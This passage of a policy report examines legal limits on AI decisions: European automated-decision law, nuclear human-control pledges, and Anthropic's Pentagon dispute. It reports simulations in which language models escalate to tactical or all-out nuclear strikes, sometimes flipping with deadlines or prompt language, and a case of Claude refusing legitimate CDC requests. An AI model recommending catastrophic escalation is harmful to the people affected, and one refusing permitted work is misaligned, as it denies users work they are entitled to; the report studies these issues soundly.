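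A high rate of agreement with the software does not prove that officials have stopped deciding, since officials who check each file carefully will still agree with an accurate system most of the time. The court also set no percentage, and an office could try to get around the test by telling its staff to overrule the software occasionally. The court has not applied this reasoning to an agency that both scores people and refuses them. Part of its concern was that the lender could not explain a score produced by another company, whereas the housing office could presumably find out how its own software works. Extending the ruling to officials seems reasonable, since an applicant is no better off when the score comes from the agency that refuses them, but it remains an inference from a case about private credit.

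### The French and Dutch rulings

In 2018 France used the exception for decisions authorised by law to let public bodies make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Challengers of the new statute told the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, that the administration would give up its duty to judge each person's situation. They also argued that self-learning algorithms would end up setting the rules, a power the constitution gives to the prime minister.

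The Council upheld the statute in decision 2018-765 DC, on several conditions. The agency must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features to the person. If the person appeals within the administration, officials must reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A judge can demand details of how the algorithm works. The agency cannot base such a decision on sensitive data, including health records.

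In the best-known part of the ruling, the Council concluded that an agency cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. The reason is that the agency must understand the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail and in intelligible form how it treated the person. An agency could still use machine learning if it checked each new version of the system before using it and could explain the results.

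The French prohibition on self-revision might not apply to most language models, because they do not change their own rules between cases. The duty to explain, which is the reason behind the prohibition, could exclude more systems. An agency can describe a formula based on income and rent, but it would struggle to explain in detail why a language model refused a particular claim. The model can write a plausible explanation, but that text may not describe how it reached the answer.

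The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes by combining official data. Civil-society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) reviewed the legislation itself, so the claimants did not need to show that an official had wrongly refused someone a benefit. Albania's opposition deputies also challenged a general arrangement, but their challenge failed because they lacked standing.

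According to its own summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court based its decision on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. Any interference with private life must be necessary and proportionate. In the central passage, translated by the Dutch blogger Bouter (2020), the court found no "fair balance" between the social value of SyRI and the intrusion, and called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

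Bouter still considered the victory a sham in practice. The objections did leave room for a new law, which might pass the same test if it had better safeguards and a more open method. But the ruling went further than Article 22 could have. It removed the legal basis for a whole government programme, and the claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had decided anything by itself. However, the reasoning depends on the use of personal data, so it would not help people who object to a budget cut that an AI system calculated from national statistics.

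### Italy's responsible official

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) allows public administrations to use AI only to support their work on administrative measures. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the human official, who "resta l'unica responsabile" (remains solely responsible) for any measure or procedure that involves AI. They must also ensure that the people concerned can find out how the AI works and that its use is traceable.

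The clause covers AI-assisted decisions as well as automated ones, which makes it broader than Article 22. A minister who signs an AI-generated refusal without reading it would satisfy the part about responsibility, as she would under the Albanian court's principles. She would probably breach the rest of the clause, because the AI would have made the decision instead of supporting hers. But Article 14 has no penalty of its own and gives administrations no extra money to comply. A claimant would have to rely on the ordinary administrative courts, which can annul decisions. In 2019 Italy's highest administrative court annulled teachers' postings that an unexplained algorithm had produced.

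Article 15, on the courts, is worded more firmly. It reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, weighing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The law reserves no comparable list of tasks to officials. Sole responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. A caseworker may have had no say in buying the system or setting her workload, yet the clause makes her responsible rather than the minister who chose both. This gives her a reason to check the output, but with only a few minutes for each file, she doesn't have time to.

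Draft Italian rules on dismissals address de facto delegation more directly than Article 14 does. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, it would not be enough for an employer to state that a human made the final decision if the AI output "substantially determines it". A dismissal that breached the rules would be void. Article 14 sets no such test for decisions by public authorities and does not void decisions that breach it.

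### What the AI Act requires of public bodies

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to a list of high-risk uses. For governments, these include assessing eligibility for essential benefits, some policing and migration work, and helping judges to research or apply the law. Companies that supply such systems must design them so that a person can monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. A public body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

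A public body must assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before it first uses them. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must report the results to the supervisory authority and register its use of the system in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

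The authority must also tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and harms them, they can ask for an explanation of the part the system played. These rights cover AI-assisted decisions even when an official really did decide, so a claimant does not first have to prove de facto delegation. (Experiments on human oversight give a better idea than the Act's text of how much a trained overseer changes.)

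A supplier can avoid the high-risk label for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome. The supplier makes this assessment itself and must document it. US agencies make a similar judgment when they decide that AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. The European exception is narrower in one respect, because a listed system that profiles people, such as a tool that predicts which benefit claimants will commit fraud, always counts as high-risk.

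These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Public authorities may have longer for older systems, since the original Act gave them until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The Act's bans on a few practices, including some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

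The postponement was far milder than New York's repeals, because the duties remain in the law with new dates. But it shows that although a single national government cannot remove a rule in an EU regulation, the EU's institutions can delay it, and national governments vote in one of those institutions.

### Who can punish a public authority

Data protection authorities enforce Article 22. They can order an agency to stop unlawful processing, and people can also go to court. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether and how far fines apply to public bodies. Germany largely exempts them, and France exempts the state itself. The Netherlands allows such fines, and in 2021 its data protection authority imposed one of €2.75 million over the tax administration's handling of childcare benefit applicants' data. Such a fine moves public money within the state, so an order to stop using a system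 may hurt an agency more.

The AI Act also lets member states set a lower maximum fine for their own ministries or exempt them. The standard maximum for breaching the main duties on users of high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. That maximum applies to duties including oversight and registration but not to the fundamental-rights assessment, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law. EU institutions face much lower fines, set on a separate scale.

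The independence of supervisors is also a problem. Italy made its National Cybersecurity Agency the main supervisor of AI systems. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* reports criticism that Italy gave the task to government agencies instead of independent authorities. The European Commission had stressed in an opinion on the bill that supervisors need full functional independence, like that of the data protection authority.

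The Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a draft decree sent to the Senate in July, partly meets this concern. It has the data protection authority supervise high-risk AI in policing, border management and justice, and it would allow supervisors to inspect without warning and impose penalties. However, the cybersecurity agency would apparently still supervise high-risk AI for public benefits, so one government body would be checking how others treat claimants.

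### A benefit refusal, a decree and a sanctions decision

If a city refuses a woman's housing benefit after an AI system scores her application, several European laws cover the decision. If no official took part, Article 22 makes the refusal unlawful unless a statute authorises it and provides safeguards. If an official signed it but routinely follows the score, the SCHUFA reasoning may lead to the same result. In France, the city would have to disclose that it used an algorithm and, on appeal, reconsider the refusal without relying on the algorithm alone. In Italy, an official would be solely responsible for the decision. From December 2027, the AI Act should add requirements for oversight, a rights assessment, registration and an explanation. The woman's main difficulty may be finding out that software scored her application.

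Now suppose the national government asks a language model to draft a decree cutting the same benefit by a tenth for everyone, and ministers adopt the text with little discussion. Article 22 does not apply because this is a policy decision. The AI Act's high-risk list covers tools for judges and tools meant to influence elections, but not drafting legislation. The Act also places duties on the company behind a general-purpose model, but those duties do not require ministers to read the text they adopt.

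National law comes closer to a binding limit on AI decision-making. Because officials had set the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance, the French Council rejected the claim that the administration had abandoned its power to make rules. This reasoning implies that letting an algorithm set them would raise a constitutional problem. But the Council did not have to decide that question, and a prime minister who signs an AI-drafted decree has still formally exercised that power.

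The reach of Italy's Article 14 is also uncertain. It covers administrative measures, which could include some ministerial decrees, but it is hard to apply to decrees that have the force of legislation. The broader Article 3 of the same law forbids any use of AI that undermines the democratic method in institutional and political life. A court could read that as protecting ministers' deliberation, but the wording is so general that a challenger would struggle to show a breach. The government could also cite the same article's declaration that the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act.

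In the last example, a sanctions decision, an AI tool searches company registers and shipping records and advises EU foreign ministers to freeze a businessman's assets because he appears to supply an arms programme. This is a decision about an individual, made as part of foreign policy. The EU's separate data protection regulation for its own institutions has a counterpart to Article 22, but the ministers vote on the listing, so the decision is not solely automated. The businessman could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the ministers follow the tool in almost every case. He would need evidence of how they had treated its other recommendations, and that evidence might be secret. Foreign-policy sanctions are not on the AI Act's high-risk list either.

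He would do better with a rule that isn't specific to AI. In its 2013 judgment on Yassin Kadi, whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism, the Court of Justice required at least one of the stated reasons for a listing to have a sufficiently solid factual basis. An unexplained AI match should fail that test. If the tool had found genuine shipping documents, the listing could stand even if no minister had read them. If the ministers had instead banned exports of machine parts to an entire country on the tool's advice, none of the European rules on automated decisions would apply.

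### National-security exemptions

A national-security exemption excludes defence, intelligence or security uses from a law. In the EU, this exemption follows from the treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act therefore does not cover a system that a private contractor uses only to select targets for an army. If the police later use the same system for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use.

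In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about laws requiring telecommunications companies to keep customers' data, the Court of Justice held that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. That reasoning is harder to apply to the AI Act, which contains an explicit security exclusion. The Council of Europe's AI convention also has a security exemption.

Italy's law excludes the intelligence services, the armed forces, the cybersecurity agency's security work and some police operations. It still requires them to respect constitutional rights and the clause on democratic institutions, but leaves the detailed rules for the intelligence services and the cybersecurity agency to government regulations. The AI Act's safeguards also do not apply to systems used for security purposes. Under the French ruling, by contrast, an agency may not base an individual decision on an algorithm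 alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a protected interest, such as national defence.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 lists national security among the reasons that can justify an interference with private life, so a government has to show that the interference is necessary. Claimants could therefore use the argument that defeated SyRI against an intelligence service that scores citizens as possible threats. Judges usually give governments more latitude in such cases, and the claimants would see less of the evidence.

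Governments have good reasons to keep the details of some systems secret, since an adversary who knows how a targeting or surveillance tool works can learn to evade it, but this does not explain why such systems should be exempt from all assessment and outside inspection. In policing and migration, the AI Act already has authorities register their systems in the non-public section of the database, and a supervisor can examine them. Defence has no similar arrangement, and EU law imposes fewer AI-specific duties on the use of AI to recommend a military strike than on its use to assess a claim for housing benefit. Creating one would require inspectors with security clearance and governments willing to admit them.

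## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions

EU law leaves defence to national governments, so a limit on AI in nuclear decisions has to come mainly from the nine states that have nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of them (China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have committed, in varying terms, to keeping people in control of any decision to use these weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents made the pledge together, which is probably the closest rival states have come to a shared limit on what AI may decide.

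Unlike most rules on automated decisions, this pledge concerns a policy decision, since a launch is a use of force that could kill millions. But it is not a binding limit, because breaking it carries no penalty. It also covers only one step in a longer process.

### Where AI could enter

Suppose a country's satellites detect heat from what may be missile launches. Software compares the signal with past launches and reports an attack with 94% confidence. Another system summarises the latest intelligence and concludes that the enemy's leaders have moved to bunkers. A planning tool then produces three possible responses, with estimates of casualties and likely retaliation. The president has about ten minutes to pick one. A communications network then authenticates the order and sends it to the missile crews.

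The president made the decision to launch, so she has followed a rule that a human must give the final order. But AI supplied the evidence of an attack, the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the list of options. If the warning was false, she could weigh all three options carefully and still start a nuclear war. She might also never consider waiting for confirmation if the planning tool had left it out. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of such AI-generated lists of options, and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment.

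Human judgment has mattered in the early stages of a launch decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. A rule requiring a human to give the final order would not have required a person in his job. It might also not cover the last stage, where a system that wrongly confirmed an order as genuine could cause a launch that no leader had chosen.

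AI in conventional weapons can also affect nuclear launch decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how such weapons could attack nuclear command systems. It also discusses pressure on states to adopt "launch on warning", which means firing before the incoming missiles land. A president in that position would still decide whether to launch, but with less time.

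### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in how much of this process they cover, and none of them is a binding limit.

| Commitment | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use | US government policy |
| French and British commitment | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Policy of the two governments |
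| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | "execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a statute |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | General Assembly resolution |

The 2022 US policy, summarised in SIPRI (2026), and the French and British commitment both cover actions that inform the decision. In the example, that could include the warning software and the intelligence summary. The policies are less clear about how much they would require of the people involved. An officer who watches the warning screen is arguably "in the loop" even if he could not recognise a false alarm.

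Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

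The two leaders did not define human control. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that, at a minimum, decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The president in the example might not meet this minimum simply for lack of time.

Two months before Lima, China declined to sign a broader text at a summit in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the 100 countries there endorsed the blueprint, which called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear use. Xi may have been able to accept the Lima statement because its wording was narrower, or Beijing may have preferred to deal with Washington directly.

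Russia was not invited to Seoul. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists Russia among the states that have affirmed the principle of human control, but notes that their exact language varies. In February 2026, India's foreign secretary restated the country's position that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, according to the state radio news service News On AIR (2026).

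### A policy without a prohibition

The US Congress passed section 1638 a month after the Lima meeting. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises it as requiring human action in the president's nuclear decisions. The text it reproduces is weaker, declaring only a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The section does not prohibit any use of AI, set a penalty or give anyone a right to sue.

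The section also encourages the use of AI at several earlier stages. Congress saw "opportunities" to use it to strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications and to make planning more efficient, as long as the military took care not to expose critical systems. A Senate bill would go further and prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, but that clause too covers only the last step.

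### The vote at the United Nations

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, which would include the warning and transmission stages. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report on how they carry out those policies. Reporting is voluntary, and the Assembly has no power to bind states on such matters.

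The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it. The nuclear-armed states that abstained were China, India and Pakistan, judging by the list of no votes in the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

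The objectors' reasons are harder to establish. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation warning against "centralized control over a critical technology", but that warning was about a companion resolution on military AI in general. According to the United Nations, the companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed.

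The nuclear-armed states may have objected to the forum. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it asks governments to explain their command systems to others. The nuclear-armed states are unlikely to have opposed human control itself, since the American policy of 2022 already covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. A state can adopt a broad policy at home, where it decides what the words mean, and still refuse to let other states hold it to that policy.

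### The first crisis simulations

Experiments with language models give some idea of what could happen at the advisory stages. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model in each run. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The study ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base.

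The study measured escalation by scoring each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaging the nations' totals. All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and in some runs the score rose by more than half in a single turn.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered a nuclear strike, and strikes made up about 0.2% or less of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took. For GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, the figure was about 7%. One reason it gave was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

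### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

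The models chose from 30 described actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons started at 450, a level that at least one side reached in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

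Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and this escalated both choices to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure. Still, testing the model only without a deadline would have given a very misleading picture of how it might advise the president with ten minutes left to decide.

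The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The number of people killed did not affect who won. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects how the models responded to a game that rewarded nuclear use, and it is weak evidence of how often they would recommend nuclear use to a government.

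### Later tests

No one appears to have directly replicated Payne's tournament. The closest follow-up is a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

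In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. They recommended a nuclear threat more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries differ in their nuclear doctrines.

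The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question could therefore give the president conflicting advice.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports far more launches in a simpler test. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed nation in the final round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt guaranteed victory if the nation launched, said that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention casualties or ethics. Five models launched in most runs under every condition. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, telling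 it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%.

All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. But the spread is so wide that test design must account for much of it.

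### What a simulation can show about real advice

These experiments do not show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. A military system would have its own instructions, data and safeguards, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. Neither their study nor Payne's had human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options, so it is weak evidence about a nuclear crisis.

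The simulations are better evidence that advice can change for reasons a leader would not see. A deadline, the language of the reasoning or a second run of the same prompt can switch a model's recommendation from restraint to a nuclear option. This is a problem for any rule that covers only the final order, because the president may approve a recommendation that the same system would have reversed a minute later. But none of the four studies had a human leader receive the advice, so they cannot show how often a leader would follow bad advice.

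They also suggest why governments find it easier to make promises about people than about models. A government can promise that a president will give the order, but it has much less basis for promising that its AI will give restrained advice. This is because no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

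### Why agreement was possible

Biden and Xi were dealing with launch orders, which are unusually distinct acts. Someone gives the order at a particular moment, and in most nuclear-armed states a known person or small group has the authority to give it. A budget cut has no such moment, since an official may take the criteria from one AI draft and the figures from another over several months. A rule that "a human must decide" would not specify which of these steps it covered.

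The American and Chinese governments also had a direct interest in each other's restraint. If faulty software launched Chinese missiles, Americans would die, and the retaliation would kill Chinese citizens. By contrast, a bad AI-drafted rule on railway brakes mostly harms people in the country that adopts it, so other governments have little reason to offer anything in return for its withdrawal.

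Finally, the pledge seemed to require little sacrifice. Sullivan said it was not a response to any immediate threat of either country handing nuclear control to AI, according to Arpu's *AI Out of Nuclear Launch Decisions, Say US and China*. But automation has some military value. Payne cites research suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible by leaving less room for a human to back down. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may therefore see the pledge as a greater sacrifice than the United States or China did.

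These conditions are weaker for conventional weapons. The danger is still shared, but armies expect AI to help them find targets and act faster than their enemies, so they would give up more by accepting a limit. SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States affirms "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. An officer could arguably exercise "human judgement" by approving a system before a battle and letting it choose targets.

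The best further agreement may be a pledge that only people will authorise attacks on another state's nuclear command systems. Such attacks are fairly distinct from other military acts, and a mistaken one could bring nuclear retaliation. Neither side would have to give up AI in the rest of its armed forces. But each would have to tell the other which satellites and communications networks it counted as nuclear command, and some of those also serve its conventional forces.

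## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use

A company that sells AI to a government can try to limit how the government uses it by writing prohibited uses into the contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the US military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. In early 2026 the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic's limits would not stop an official from using AI to cut a budget or draft a regulation, but the dispute tested whether a supplier's terms can restrain a government at all.

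### From contract talks to a blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out the two uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

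Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the objection about weapons but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

The Pentagon answered that existing rules already covered both concerns. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. Anthropic worried about loopholes in those rules, according to an NBC report quoted in Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026). The two sides' stated aims were much the same, but they disagreed about whether a contractor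 could hold the government to them.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He threatened that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

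The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

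Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury stopped all use of it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, although the dispute did not involve veterans' services.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a hearing beforehand. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument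 was that it distrusted the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute 2–1 on 25 September. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives were irrelevant. He also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

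The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court, on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

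### What a supplier can see and do

If a contract barred mass surveillance and a military unit asked Claude to trace everyone whose phone was near a protest in any of ten cities, Anthropic would probably not find out. According to Lin's order, the company cannot see the military's prompts. The version of Claude built for national-security customers gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. To learn of the request, the company would have to rely on a whistleblower, a journalist or a contractor who mentioned it.

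If Anthropic did discover a breach, it could not alter the model or shut it down. It could complain, go to court over the contract or refuse to supply the next model. Refusal would hurt the Pentagon more as the old model fell behind its rivals, but the surveillance could continue in the meantime. The contract term is a legal rule, so it meets part of the test for a binding limit, but it does badly on the rest because the supplier can rarely establish a breach and has only slow remedies when it does.

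Even asking questions can count against a supplier. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during a military operation. The complaint turned out to rest on a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use. A supplier that cannot see how customers use its product has to ask, and the Pentagon treated a question as a sign of hostility.

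Training a model to refuse certain requests avoids the problem of detection, since the model refuses whether or not anyone is watching. But it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit counted trained refusals as manipulation. Under that ruling, a supplier that chooses this more effective kind of limit gives the government a ground for excluding it.

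### What rival companies agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. His January order implies that companies signing new contracts must accept "any lawful use", but the exact terms they agreed to are harder to establish. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater", but a competitor's angry memo is weak evidence of what the contract contains. He apologised for the memo in a March statement by Anthropic, which added that OpenAI itself had called the deal confusing. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

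The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Claude, and used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By 20 November, Michael was saying that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader than the two uses in Lin's account.

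One company's refusal therefore delays a government by some months. If every leading company had refused, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier, but a few executives would have been setting defence policy.

### Who should set the limit

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to companies having that role at all. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. Michael's best evidence for this is his sworn account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, a call that a commander under attack could hardly wait for.

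Anthropic denies wanting any part in operational decisions and describes its exceptions as broad areas of use. Thayer's objection is strong against a phone call in the middle of an operation but weaker against a contract term, because the Pentagon can read the term before signing and can buy elsewhere. Still, voters cannot remove Amodei, and a company can drop its limits whenever it likes. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions on military use by the time of its break with the Pentagon.

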